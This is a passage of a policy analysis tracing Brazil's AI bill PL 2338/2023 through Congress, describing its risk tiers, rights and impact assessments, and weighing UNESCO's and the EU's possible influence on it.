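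### From the jurists to the Chamber

In 2022 a Senate commission of jurists drafted a single text to replace three earlier AI bills. It delivered the draft in early December, days before UNESCO launched the RAM. One of the earlier bills, PL 21/2020, had mostly listed principles, while the jurists' draft set out specific rights and duties. Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, introduced the draft as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023.

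A temporary Senate committee had up to 120 days to examine the bill and took more than a year. It received almost 200 amendments and approved the text after a deal between the parties, according to Brasil de Fato (2024). The full Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024. The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 17 March 2025, as shown in its procedural record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023).

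The Chamber gave the bill to a special committee. The committee's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, writes its report and proposes changes to the bill's text. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) set a deadline of 25 November 2025 for the report, with debate and a vote to follow by the end of the year.

The committee held twelve hearings between May and September 2025. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research organisation, counted the speakers from the second hearing onwards. The private sector supplied 33.1% of them, government 27.7%, civil society 21.6%, and the technical and scientific community 15%. The count doesn't show whose arguments persuaded Ribeiro.

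Ribeiro was still writing in June 2026, when Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, ruled out a vote that week, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026). Motta also wanted to talk to the Senate first, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). This was practical, since any bill the Chamber amends must go back to the Senate. By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

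On 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). It was still there on 5 November, according to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). None of the sources found reports a vote by early December. On 3 December 2026 the Chamber passed a different technology bill, PL 4675/25, on competition in digital markets, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*.

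### What the bill would require

The bill sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to people and their fundamental rights. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by the government. High-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who can receive an essential public service, would be legal but carry extra duties.

The Senate changed the rights that the bill gives to people affected by AI. Marcela Mattiuzzo spoke at a Senate hearing on 26 October 2023 for Ibrac, an institute that studies competition, consumer affairs and trade. She objected that the draft gave people the same rights whatever the system's risk, according to the transcript in Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2023). The text the Senate passed resolves much of this objection. Anyone affected by an AI system would have rights to privacy, to non-discrimination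 and to know that they are dealing with AI. The rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to have a human review it would apply only to high-risk systems.

Developers and deployers of high-risk systems would also have to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, which identifies risks to fundamental rights and measures to reduce them. This assessment corresponds to UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, which examines a single system, rather than to the RAM.

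| | The bill's algorithmic impact assessment | UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems, in business or government | Mainly officials who buy AI systems for government |
| When | When the system goes on the market, with updates throughout its life | During procurement, before the system is in use |
| Is it published? | The conclusions are public, except for trade secrets | The Recommendation asks for openness to the public "where appropriate" |
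| Is it compulsory? | Yes, if the bill becomes law | No, unless a government makes it so |

The bill goes further than UNESCO on all four points, mainly because it covers private companies. A government could still use UNESCO's questions to meet its own duty under the bill. Prestes's team may have recommended this, since the question comes up in the RAM process, but no source found confirms it.

A National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA) would supervise all this. The data protection authority (ANPD) would lead it, and existing regulators would oversee AI in their own sectors. Several groups wanted a place in the system. Senator Laércio Oliveira proposed three seats for employers' confederations, according to the last addendum to the Senado Federal rapporteur's report. Data Privacy Brasil's (2025) separate proposals for improving the bill gave the SIA more pages than any other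 subject.

### The government's own bill

President Lula sent Congress a second bill, PL 6237/2025, in December 2025 (Baumert, 2025, *Brazilian president submits new AI governance framework to Congress*). It covers only the supervisory system.

CGI.br (2026), the committee that sets guidelines for the internet in Brazil, explains that the government wanted to avoid a constitutional defect. Only the president can propose laws that create federal executive bodies or give them new duties, so a court could strike down an SIA that Congress designed on its own.

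The two bills differ over who would direct the supervision of AI. PL 2338/2023 puts the ANPD in charge. The government's bill puts the ANPD under a new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence, made up of the ANPD and five ministries. Ministries also buy and use AI, so some of the supervised bodies would help to direct the supervision.

The ANPD would keep considerable powers under the government's bill. It could issue binding rules on impact assessments and incident reports, and ask what data trained a high-risk system used in the public sector, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance*. The government's stated reason for the bill is that the executive must be prepared to implement whichever model Congress chooses. This is a concern about readiness, but the summary of the government's reasons does not mention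 UNESCO's assessment.

### UNESCO's message to the jurists

The clearest contact between UNESCO and the jurists who drafted the bill is an email of 17 October 2022. Fábio Eon, of UNESCO's Brasília office, sent them the Portuguese text of UNESCO's Recommendation, *Recomendação sobre a Ética da Inteligência Artificial* (2022), as a "modest contribution". He pointed out that Brazil was among the 193 states that had approved it, and offered to discuss it further. The Senate keeps the email together with the attached Recommendation.

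The Recommendation calls for governments to apply it through laws where necessary, and the first of its eleven policy areas is ethical impact assessment. The jurists therefore had access to a UNESCO text on impact assessment before they finished their own.

The email proves that its contents were delivered, but not that the jurists used them. It arrived less than two months before the jurists finished, after they had worked for more than half a year. They could also have read the Recommendation earlier, as it had been public since November 2021. Eon could not have passed on findings from Brazil's assessment, because it had not begun. He later helped coordinate the Portuguese edition of the RAM, so UNESCO's office had one official who knew both the method and the Senate's work. No later message from him to the Senate has been found.

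### Who spoke at the hearings

Cynthia Picolo, one of the six known members of the RAM team, spoke by video at the same Senate hearing as Mattiuzzo. The Senate lists her as president of LAPIN, a civil society organisation, and does not connect her with UNESCO. The month of UNESCO's invitation is unknown, so she may not have been working on the assessment by then. LAPIN worked on technology policy and had its own reasons to take part.

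The Federal Public Defender's Office, where two other members of the team work, had also written to the jurists before the invitation. The team's members thus had access to the people writing the law, but through their usual jobs.

Time'i Assurini, the indigenous leader, is not on the list of speakers for 26 October, so he probably addressed the Senate at another session that month. Prestes and colleagues don't name the civil society organisations that got him the hearing, so LAPIN may have been one of them. However, they don't present his appearance as part of the RAM.

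No mention of the RAM has been found in the hearing records of either house. A full search of the transcripts might find one, and Picolo's speech is the best place to start. If she described the assessment to the senators, her speech would be the first documented link between it and the bill, but it wouldn't show that they acted on it.

### UNESCO or the European Union?

The European Union is the obvious alternative source for much of the bill. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, almost a year before the jurists began. The proposal banned some uses and regulated others as high-risk, as the Brazilian bill does. UNESCO's Recommendation has no comparable tiers. Mattiuzzo told the senators that Brazilians generally took the EU as their benchmark, and that the jurists' report made this explicit. Together, this evidence suggests that the bill's risk tiers came from the EU.

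EU influence is a weaker explanation for the rest of the bill. Mattiuzzo thought that no other country had created specific rights for people affected by AI. Brazil's 2018 data protection law is a more likely model for these rights, because it already let people ask for a review of automated decisions.

The impact assessment is the part of the bill that UNESCO's Recommendation is most likely to have influenced, but the Brazilian jurists had other models to work from. In 2021, the Recommendation called for impact assessments that covered human rights. The European Commission's proposal that year required companies to check that high-risk systems met its technical and legal requirements, but not to assess their effects on fundamental rights. EU legislators added that duty after the jurists had finished. However, Canada's government was already using a tool called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment,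 almost the same name as in the Brazilian bill, and Brazil's data protection law had its own impact report.

The risk tiers, the rights and the impact assessment were all in the jurists' draft, so UNESCO's readiness assessment (RAM) could only have influenced later changes. In one such change, the Senate separated rights for everyone from rights for people affected by high-risk systems, after Ibrac had asked at a public hearing for a closer fit between rights and risk. Other groups may have asked for the same thing, but Ibrac's dated request can at least be compared with the text as possible evidence of influence. Prestes's team has no public list of requests that would allow the same comparison.

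In the team's July 2024 article, Prestes and colleagues seem to criticize the bill more than they claim to have shaped it. They object to the lack of indigenous participation in making the law. They also warn against imported regulation, which could apply to the EU's risk tiers that the Senate kept when it passed the bill five months later.

One provision in the government's bill is closer to the team's concerns. According to CGI.br, an advisory committee on regulation and innovation would include people affected by AI, along with civil society and business. An indigenous or quilombola representative could presumably fill such a seat, though CGI.br does not mention one being reserved for them. Consulting affected people is a common demand in AI policy, so the provision is weak evidence of the team's influence. CGI.br, which itself wants a seat on the committee, does not mention UNESCO in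 its note on the bill.

### Rules first or capacity first?

The dispute over the bill is partly about when Brazil should adopt detailed rules. Mattiuzzo described two positions to the senators. The first is that a country without a developed AI strategy should begin with broad principles and leave detailed rules for later. The second is that it needs the rules early because they steer how companies develop the technology.

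Ibrac leaned towards strategy. Mattiuzzo noted that Canada had begun its strategic discussion in 2017, the EU had a coordinated plan from 2018, and South Korea followed in 2019, all before or alongside their debates on regulation. She thought Brazil's 2021 strategy still needed a great deal of work, especially on industrial policy. If Congress chose detailed rules, she wanted them to match the country's wider aims.

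Other critics worry about the rules themselves. IAB, a national lawyers' institute, accepts that Brazil needs an AI law but warns against legislating on something lawmakers don't yet understand, and against blocking innovation with too many rules. An article in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) argues that the bill could create uncertainty for businesses despite its promise of predictability. This concern is reasonable because the bill leaves much of the detail to regulators, although a more detailed law would become outdated sooner. Brazil's federal audit court wanted regulation that could adapt quickly, according to Senado Federal (2024). PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026) reported that Ribeiro has called for a "living law".

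Practical difficulties in using AI also support the case for building capacity. At a Chamber hearing on 16 September 2025, a speaker cited a survey in which 98% of employees were interested in using generative AI but 72% had difficulty using it. The speaker also said that 52% of AI projects fail because of high costs and mistakes in estimating them, according to the summary by Câmara dos Deputados. Compliance costs could make some of those projects harder to finish. But most of the bill's duties apply only to high-risk projects, and the figures don't show how many of the projects would fall into that category.

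Supporters of binding rules can answer that AI is already affecting people. Patrícia Peck, a digital ethics specialist who spoke at the October 2023 hearing, wanted a law limited to essentials and adapted to each sector, but had no doubt that Brazil needed one, partly because criminals were already using AI for fraud. Mattiuzzo herself gave the example of facial recognition that fails on black people because its developers trained it mostly on white men. If such a system wrongly locks someone out of a public service, that person needs a way to challenge the decision now. A national strategy doesn't provide one, and neither do principles unless they come with rights that a court or regulator can enforce.

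The argument for putting strategy before regulation has also weakened somewhat since 2023. The government produced its AI plan in July 2024, before the Senate voted, and most of the money is for infrastructure and business. In June 2026 Ribeiro wanted Congress to prioritise incentives for data centres, but in a separate bill (Sobreira, 2026, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*). Congress can therefore support the industry and regulate it in either order.

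Brazil's capacity to supervise AI is a more serious problem. To spot what is missing from a company's impact assessment, the ANPD needs staff with technical and legal training, which better data centres can't replace. The regulators for health, banking and other sectors need such staff too. Without them, companies could complete the paperwork without changing what they do. The plan's axis on regulation and governance has no action specifically for training or hiring these regulators. This is a reason to fund the regulators and phase in the duties, perhaps starting with the government's own systems, rather than postpone the law.

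A readiness assessment can help with that kind of sequencing, because thorough answers to the RAM's questions about institutions and skills could show which Brazilian regulators could start supervising AI at once and which would need more time. The answers could not settle how much risk Brazilians should accept, or how much companies should pay to reduce it. The method also does not imply that a country should wait until it is ready. Chile's assessment recommended new legislation and regulatory sandboxes at the same time.
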